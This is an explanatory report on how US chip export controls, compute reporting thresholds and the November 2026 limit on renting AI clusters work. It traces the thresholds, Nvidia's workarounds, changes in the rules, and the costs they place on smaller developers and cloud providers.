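# Chip export controls, compute reporting and limits on renting AI clusters: how they work and what they cost smaller developers

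## Why do governments try to govern AI through computing power?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Over the past four years, controlling it has become one of the main ways governments intervene in AI. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Since 19 November 2026, another US rule has limited rentals of these chips by companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. These measures rest on the idea that a government with some control over the hardware can influence who builds advanced AI, or at least find out that someone is building it.

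### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and analysts often give the size of a data centre in "H100 equivalents". A cluster is a large number of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

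In a training run, a model learns from data. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The cluster feeds data through the model and repeatedly corrects the weights, for weeks or months, until the model's predictions are good. Using the trained model is called inference. One chatbot answer takes far less compute than the training run, but there are so many answers that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

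Rules on computing power use two measures with easily confused abbreviations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOPS for the number of operations that hardware performs each second and FLOP for the total number that a training run requires.

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves about 30% of that. At this rate, one H100 would take more than 10,000 years to reach the threshold, a cluster of 20,000 would take a little over six months, and a million would in principle take about four days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee would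 pass a million H100 equivalents in July 2026.

The price is harder to estimate. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but they calculated that figure for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimated amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. At the same rates, 10^26 operations would have cost about $500 million.

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

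Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The standard case for regulating compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, policy institutes and universities. They argue first that compute matters, because training with more of it has reliably produced more capable models, and the amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350 million times in thirteen years. They argue second that governments can control compute, because it has four properties that the other ingredients lack or share only in part. They used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate each ingredient and the finished model on these properties.

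| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column helps explain why so much attention goes to the period before a model exists. A trained model is a file, and anyone who downloads or steals it can run copies on fairly modest hardware, where regulators are unlikely to find them.

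Large AI clusters are detectable because they need buildings, cooling equipment and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity in November 2026, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project used satellite images and permit records to cover 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That is good coverage for an institute that cannot compel anyone to provide information, but it omits more than half of the total. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a picture of a cooling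 plant does not show whether the site's chips are training one very large model or serving many customers.

Chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published ideas are harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Exclusion from hardware is still far from complete. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China.

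Computing power is **quantifiable** in that an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is. It is harder to find out how much compute a particular training run used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Meters inside the chips might eventually provide a way to check. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before such chips are common enough to be useful.

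Rules on AI hardware are workable because few companies supply it. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chip design is less concentrated than it looked in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. On a wider count that includes chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, the chart publisher Voronoi gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025. China's own industry remains far behind, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Ansari nonetheless thinks that supply will stay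 concentrated enough for hardware rules to work for only a limited time, and that this time is already getting shorter.

Some of the four properties therefore hold better than others. A government can learn a good deal about where the big clusters are and can make chips hard to obtain, but it knows much less about what people do with the chips they have.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

The standard objection to compute rules is that the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't reliably indicate what the model can do, which is what worries governments. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year, and a model that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold can later be trained below it. Specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins,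 outperformed people after being trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, at least a hundred times fewer than GPT-4. Small changes after training can matter too. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with public weights.

A newer difficulty is that developers no longer spend nearly all their compute on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that later improvements typically took much less compute than pre-training. Developers have since put far more into reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score, and into letting a finished model work longer on each question. A regulator can write a rule that includes reinforcement learning in the training total. But a count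 of training operations excludes the extra compute used to answer questions, even though it also makes the system more capable.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends compute thresholds but agrees that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct. The difficulty is that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen the model's weights. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its plans before training begins. On this view, the threshold serves as a first filter to pick out the few projects that deserve a closer look, and later tests determine whether there is cause for concern. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, also describes compute as a way to help choose which systems should face extra evaluation.

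Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt large training runs, argue that capability tests find only the dangers that testers thought to look for. They would use test results to adjust the compute threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Better algorithms also help the developers with the largest clusters. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, each year's most capable models will probably still come from a few companies with a great deal of it.

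The argument that compute thresholds are only a first filter is convincing for rules that lead to a closer look, provided somebody keeps the threshold up to date. It doesn't address dangerous small models, for which Sastry and colleagues say governments need other policies. It is also a much weaker defence of rules that withhold chips, because a developer with a harmless project loses only some time filling in forms under a reporting rule, but goes without the hardware if refused an export licence. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that because governments cannot reliably monitor how exported chips are used, export controls target whole countries and organisations, and so stop beneficial research as well.

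### Three instruments and two purposes

Export controls let a government deny chips to certain destinations or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires sellers to get an export licence before shipping certain chips to them. BIS identifies these chips largely by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

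Reporting duties let governments know about large AI projects. A developer that plans a training run above a set threshold of computing power, or a company that owns a cluster above one, has to notify the government and may also have to share safety test results. The duty does not by itself prevent anyone from training a model or building a cluster.

Limits on rental deal with remote access, which means using chips over the internet without possessing them. Most AI developers work this way, so a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent the same chip in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to close that route. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies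 to chip sales. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

Export controls and rental limits serve mainly to deny a rival state an advantage. When BIS tightened the chip controls in 2023, it referred to chips "critical for military advantage", according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023). Morrison Foerster describes a broader aim of limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for any advanced model, including civilian ones, because the contest is economic as well as military.

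Reporting rules mainly give governments early warning of new leading models. Before these rules existed, Belfield writes, governments learned of such a model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. With advance notice, officials can arrange tests of whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Rules meant to deny access to chips have to be broader than rules meant to give warning. Opponents of a denial policy actively look for ways around it, so governments keep extending it to substitutes, neighbouring countries and rented chips. A warning system depends on companies that mostly comply, and it can exempt everyone below the threshold. The two purposes can also conflict. Sastry and colleagues caution that cutting buyers off encourages smuggling and, over time, a separate supply chain, which the governments that wrote the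 controls would be less able to observe. Know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to establish who their customers are and who owns them, are useful for both purposes because the same check can expose a forbidden customer or an unreported training run.

### Whose costs, and which costs

Most of the argument about these rules concerns China as a state and the handful of companies that train the largest models. But the rules also affect smaller developers, meaning start-ups, universities, open-source groups and small cloud providers without the money or chip supply of the largest firms. They affect four groups differently. Chinese start-ups face the controls because of where they are based, whatever they intend to build. Small cloud providers have to vet customers and may lose some of them. Developers in third countries are affected because they are on supply routes that BIS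 wants to close, though they are not the target. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American start-ups and universities need no export licence to buy chips at home, so any effect on them comes mostly through reporting duties and the market.

These rules can hurt a developer in three ways. It may get less compute because chips are unavailable, slower, late or more expensive. It may have to handle licence applications, customer checks and reports, and pay lawyers to prepare them. It may also become less competitive with large rivals, even with the same chips as before, because customers and investors prefer companies less affected by the rules.

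The new licence requirement for the five countries shows how paperwork, reduced access to compute and lost customers can combine. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. An American cloud company equipping a data centre in Malaysia can therefore avoid the licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The competitor has to deal with the paperwork immediately. If the licence comes late or not at all, it also has less compute, and its customers can go to the American company in the meantime.

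The five largest American cloud and technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chip controls were in force throughout, but those companies were also spending enormous sums on data centres, so the figure cannot show that regulation caused smaller rivals to lose share. Belfield expects compliance to take only a small fraction of what a company spends on developing a leading model, which is plausible for a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars. But a small cloud provider that has to trace the ultimate owner of each large customer has far less revenue to cover the cost.

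## What do chip export controls restrict, and why?

The American controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For each sale, the seller has to work out whether it needs an export licence, based on what the chip can do, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. If the sale needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant one. The test described here has been in force since 19 November 2026, when BIS last changed it.

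### How a seller tests a sale

The seller starts by classifying the product. The regulations give each controlled item a code, and BIS created two for AI hardware in October 2022: 3A090 for chips, and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some products already had another code, often because they include encryption. Since 2023, the regulations have added ".z" to that code if the product reaches the performance covered by 3A090 or 4A090. An AI server may therefore be classified as 5A002.z instead of 4A090, but the controls on it are much the same.

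Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), four researchers at MIT, give the formula in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*:

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × b

MAC TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The letter b is the length of the numbers in bits. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so without b a chip could score higher by working less precisely.

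Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a figure that already counts multiplications and additions separately. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs about 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,370, or half the threshold. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. The regulations ignore the doubled speeds that manufacturers often advertise, which a chip reaches only when half of the numbers are zeros in a set pattern.

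The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The H20's die is the same size, but its density is about 2.9.

| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first route | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second route | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
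| 3A090.b, first route | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second route | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 19.4 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | About 2.9 |

The law firm Baker McKenzie describes 3A090.a as covering the most powerful data-centre chips and 3A090.b as covering weaker ones that could still train large AI systems. The rules also depend on whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. This exempts most gaming chips, but the fastest exceed the 4,800 performance threshold and need a licence anyway. 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

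The seller then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In October 2022 the new chip requirement applied only to China. A year later BIS extended it to the rest of D:5 and to D:1 and D:4, the groups for countries that raise national security or missile concerns, but left out close partners. BIS wanted to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced the list with a worldwide requirement that BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule brought back the old list, along with the five countries it added.

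A sale to any other country can still need a licence because of who the buyer is. Since November 2023, the requirement has applied to every company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever it takes delivery. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that the test covers the purchaser, anyone who receives the goods on the way, the final recipient and the end user.

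The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. A seller needs a licence if it knows, or thinks it highly likely, that certain items will go into a supercomputer in China or another D:5 country. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Under the remote access rule, use in data centres that supply significant compute to companies from those countries also triggers the requirement. BIS can also tell an individual company in writing that a product needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use, even if the product's classification would not require one.

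Exporters that need a licence may still get one, and BIS publishes how it will treat each kind of application. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries, Macau and companies with headquarters there, and a presumption of approval for the other listed destinations. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters can ship some chips just under the main threshold without a licence if they notify BIS.

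Suppose the German subsidiary of a Chinese company orders a server from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The server contains B300s, Nvidia's strongest chips of 2025, each with a TPP of about 56,000. The chips fall under 3A090.a and the server under 4A090 or a z code. Germany is not on the list of destinations, so a German-owned buyer would need no licence for ordinary use. The subsidiary needs one because its parent is Chinese, and BIS would presumably refuse the licence under the 2023 policy.

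The steps are manageable for a company with export lawyers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the controls, estimated that the new chip requirements would produce 1,600 extra licence applications a year. One commenter warned that only a few specialists could fully understand the rule, and that small and medium-sized businesses would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing legal sales. BIS disagreed that the text was so obscure, but in 2023 it simplified the calculations and added five warning signs to help sellers recognise suspicious orders. The concern is still reasonable, because a cautious supplier loses little by refusing a small order from an unfamiliar start-up abroad, and this can leave the start-up without chips it may legally buy.

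### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A control on goods leaving American ports would miss many of these chips. BIS therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

The version for AI chips dates from October 2022. It covers a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 limits if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as the programs engineers use to lay out circuits. It also covers the chip if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is a direct product of American technology, so one important machine can be enough. At first the rule applied only when the seller knew that the chip, or something containing it, was going to China. It now applies worldwide,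 and Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept this scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ships AI servers to Indonesia may therefore need the US government's permission, even though the servers never enter the United States.

The controls also restrict Chinese chip designers, many of which have no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Under the 2022 rule, exporting the production technology for an advanced AI chip from China requires an American licence if a company headquartered in China developed that technology using specified American software. So a Chinese start-up that cannot buy an H100 also cannot design an equivalent and order it from TSMC without that licence. BIS applied a broader version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 organisations already on its Entity List,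 a blacklist of foreign buyers. They include the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and several universities and national supercomputing centres.

The controls work only while American software and machines are hard to replace. Many commenters on the 2022 rule feared that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American content. BIS responded by requiring exporters to print the relevant codes on their invoices, so that companies further along the supply chain would know what they had received. This makes the rule easier to follow but does little to reduce the incentive to find other suppliers.

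### Four years of workarounds and patches

Nvidia found a weakness in the 2022 rule within weeks. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections that could move at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip. BIS had reason to include connection speed, because the chips in a cluster constantly exchange results during training. But a chip with slower connections was free of the new requirement, whatever its TPP. Nvidia produced the A800 and H800, which were basically its A100 and H100 with slower connections. The H800 also had less capacity for 64-bit calculations, which matter little for AI. Both chips' TPP stayed well within the controlled range.

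Any fixed threshold creates this temptation. By keeping a chip slightly under the limit, a manufacturer keeps a large market that it would otherwise lose, and its customers give up very little. Designers will cut whatever buyers will miss least. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS concluded that the new chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

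BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) removed connection speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, listed the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, among the affected products. The restrictions on the most powerful chips took effect on 23 October, more than three weeks before the rest of the rule. BIS has generally put such rules into force first and invited comments afterwards. It told companies asking for more time that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

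The 2023 rule also added a performance density test to address a workaround that was not yet common. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS expected buyers to get around a limit on single chips by purchasing more, smaller ones. For example, if an H100 design were cut into eight equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below 4,800. But each would also have an eighth of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would fall under 3A090.a. If the design were cut into ten parts, 3A090.a would not cover them, because each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and the density test starts at 1,600. However, the buyer would then have to connect ten chips to do the work of one, and would lose speed.

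Nvidia responded to the density limit with the H20, a large chip with reduced processing performance. Its TPP of about 2,370 is just below the 2,400 at which the first route into 3A090.b begins, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 needed for the second. The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H800, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. Fast memory is particularly useful for inference, when the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to produce an answer. The H20 became the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

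In April 2025 the government stopped this trade without changing the thresholds. It told Nvidia by letter that the H20 and any chip with similar memory or connection speeds needed a licence for China because of the risk that it would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. A buyer planning a cluster of H20s in March could not have predicted from the technical limits that the chips would be unavailable in May and legal again by the end of the summer.

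The government's own drafting then made it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The test dated from November 2023, but in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for those chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting on whether Chinese AI companies had used the uncertainty to buy advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One unnamed person in the supply chain put the number at hundreds of thousands of chips, but a single anonymous source can give only a rough idea of the trade's scale.

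BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, stated that the headquarters test had applied all along. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for these chips in every country outside the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that servers containing the chips are also covered. Nvidia told Reuters that it already had a Commerce Department letter saying the same thing. Smaller sellers without such a letter had to interpret the regulations themselves. BIS did not make genuine data-centre operators switch off or return chips they already had, at least until further notice, so companies that had bought chips during the gap could keep using them.

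Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, objected that under the guidance a Chinese company could still order chips from a foundry through a shell company abroad. BIS had tried to prevent this in January 2025 with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which made foundries presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer belonged under 3A090.a. McGuire argued that foundries such as TSMC no longer had to apply this scrutiny. The November 2026 rule left designers from certain countries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. That may well make shell companies less useful, but honest chip start-ups in those countries must also prove more before a foundry can accept their orders.

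### The performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the gap these limits create between the chips available in the United States and those a restricted country can buy. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, applied the 2022 and 2025 versions of the rules to each, and compared the strongest chip overall with the strongest one below the limits. The 2025 version used the TPP and density thresholds that BIS introduced in 2023.

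The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, the best chip that the 2022 rule would have allowed, and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best chip under the 2023 thresholds. In December 2025 the government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This brought the ratio back to 3.54, because the H200 is from the same generation of Nvidia chips as the H800 and has the same peak speed. By this measure, the decision undid the whole effect of the 2023 thresholds. The H200 is also better for training than the H800, since it has more memory and its connections run at full speed.

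For a small company, a chip's price may matter more than the best performance available. A dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as one spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on H200s. Even the larger of these gaps in value for money was much smaller than the gap in speed. A Chinese developer could make up part of the difference by buying more H20s, if it could also pay for the extra electricity, space and networking.

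These ratios describe the thresholds, not what Chinese developers had. They are based on theoretical peak speeds and leave out memory, smuggling, and comparable chips sold by companies outside American control. The peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled about every 1.4 years. If that pace continued and the limits stayed fixed, a ratio of 23.6 would pass 90 in under three years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They point to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to America and continental Europe. The comparison is loose, since a skilled mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine from memory and nobody can do that with an advanced chip factory. But it fits Sastry and colleagues' warning about separate supply chains.

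### The changing purpose of the controls

BIS first justified the chip controls in military terms. In 2022 it wrote of "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and mentioned nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, intelligence and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The controls also covered civilian buyers. In the part of the rule on chip manufacturing, BIS said that China was deliberately removing the barriers between civilian research and the arms industry, which made it harder to tell what a purchase was for. Much of the case for restricting Chinese start-ups' access to chips depends on this claim, but the rule offers little evidence about how often the armed forces benefit from chips held by private companies.

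In 2023 the stated aim was still to deny China "critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities", but BIS gave more weight to AI models, saying that those trained on advanced chips could help design and use weapons. By December 2024 the emphasis had moved further. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's additions as meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. A month later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS named the effect of "advanced dual-use AI models" on national security as the concern behind the controls. Dual-use models are those with both civilian and military uses, which includes almost any powerful general-purpose model.

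During 2025 the US government also began using the controls as a bargaining tool. In about three months, it went from treating the H20 chip as a supercomputer risk to including it in a deal over magnets. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes how the administration then opened the way for H200 sales, subject to security conditions and a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States. Supporters of these sales also argue that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American technology if they can buy it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found little sign of this, because China's government was still pushing its companies towards domestic chips. The paper concluded that Washington had not decided whether to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or only influence the conditions in which they develop.

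With its rule of November 2026, BIS turned its focus back to AI itself. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it aimed to make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to "train advanced SI models". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substitutes for AI. BIS still gave military reasons, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but it now wanted to prevent the training of the model.

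The purpose of the controls matters a great deal to a Chinese start-up with no military customers. If the aim is to keep chips from the armed forces, the start-up's loss of compute is an unwanted side effect, which better checks on buyers could in principle reduce. If the aim is to hold back advanced AI in China generally, a promising start-up is one of the intended targets. If the aim is bargaining leverage, the start-up's chip supply depends on negotiations over magnets and tariffs in which it has no part.

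## How do limits on renting computing power work?

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could lawfully rent one. The chip stayed in a data centre in Japan, Indonesia or the United States, and the company sent its data and received the trained model over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has required an American export licence for large rentals from foreign data centres. The rule works indirectly, by controlling what the chips' owners may use them for.

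### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that pass from one country or owner to another, and renting out remote access to a computer transfers none of these. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It also concluded that a company could host a program on an American server for people abroad to use, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

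Nobody was renting clusters to train large AI models in 2009, so the opinion became important only in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of the chips themselves. The headquarters test of November 2023 did not close the gap either. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the test is an end-user control. It therefore depends on who receives the chips, and in a rental the data centre receives them. A Malaysian operator with Malaysian owners passed the test even if all its customers were Chinese.

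BIS's one tool for foreign data centres was attaching conditions to the licences under which they bought chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, wrote in May that BIS had not historically used it. A recent exception is the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, which requires the recipient to screen its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. But BIS can attach conditions only to sales that need a licence, and ordinary sales to data centres in countries such as Japan did not need one.

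BIS has even less power over data centres inside the United States. A sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. A Chinese developer could therefore rent from an American cloud provider in the United States as well as from a foreign one. Tan thinks this probably happens but finds much less evidence of it than of renting abroad. Chinese companies seem to prefer other countries, most likely because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence within its own borders.

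### The known rentals

The best-documented case involving a smaller developer is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the newest generation, through a data centre in Indonesia. The company was training AI systems for finance and science. A month later Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

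These arrangements were legal and many were long-term. Customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time, and Tan expects Chinese companies to take much of what is being built there. This is good evidence that large Chinese companies depended on foreign rentals, but much weaker evidence that start-ups did, because INF Tech is the only start-up among the named cases and nobody has published a count of the others.

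### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers. The rules would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, find out who ultimately owned them, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. BIS based the proposal on emergency powers against foreign hackers, which are separate from export control law.

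The proposal would have given officials information and let them restrict particular customers or countries, but it set no general limit on rentals. It would also not have covered the INF Tech case if the Indonesian operator was renting out its own servers, because the duty fell on American providers and their resellers. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

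A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export control law to the remote use of controlled hardware, so that BIS could regulate the rental itself. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised one by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was still a bill in May 2026, and Tan reported opposition from industry groups and foreign governments, which were wary of such a broad power over an international service.

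The bill would restrict rentals only through regulations that BIS would still have to write. Cloud providers would then have to check that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Providers that failed to comply could face civil or criminal penalties, whether they operated abroad or in the United States. The bill would therefore cover both the foreign and domestic routes, while the rule BIS issued in November under existing law mainly covers the foreign one.

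### What the remote access rule requires

The rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing a significant volume of compute to certain customers. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the total processing performance of all the relevant chips added together. The section covers products in 3A090 and 4A090 and their .z equivalents, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and it also covers related software and technology. It does not cover chips below the 3A090 limits, such as the H20.

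Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters, the same test BIS already applied to chip buyers. A data centre in Tokyo or Frankfurt therefore needs a licence for the same customers as one in Jakarta. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the affected data centres as being in the embargoed countries.

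**Knowledge** includes thinking a forbidden use highly likely, as in the supercomputer rule, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoided looking at the facts. A chip supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking a data centre about its customers. BIS expects suppliers, foundries and data centres to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. This covers more kinds of ownership than the licence test does. For example, a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese minority investor may need no licence, but its provider still has to find out about the investor and decide whether the stake matters.

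The limit covers direct and indirect access to compute supplied "to or for" the restricted company. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the limit by renting through a reseller in a third country. The wording also seems to cover a foreign contractor that trains a model on the developer's behalf.

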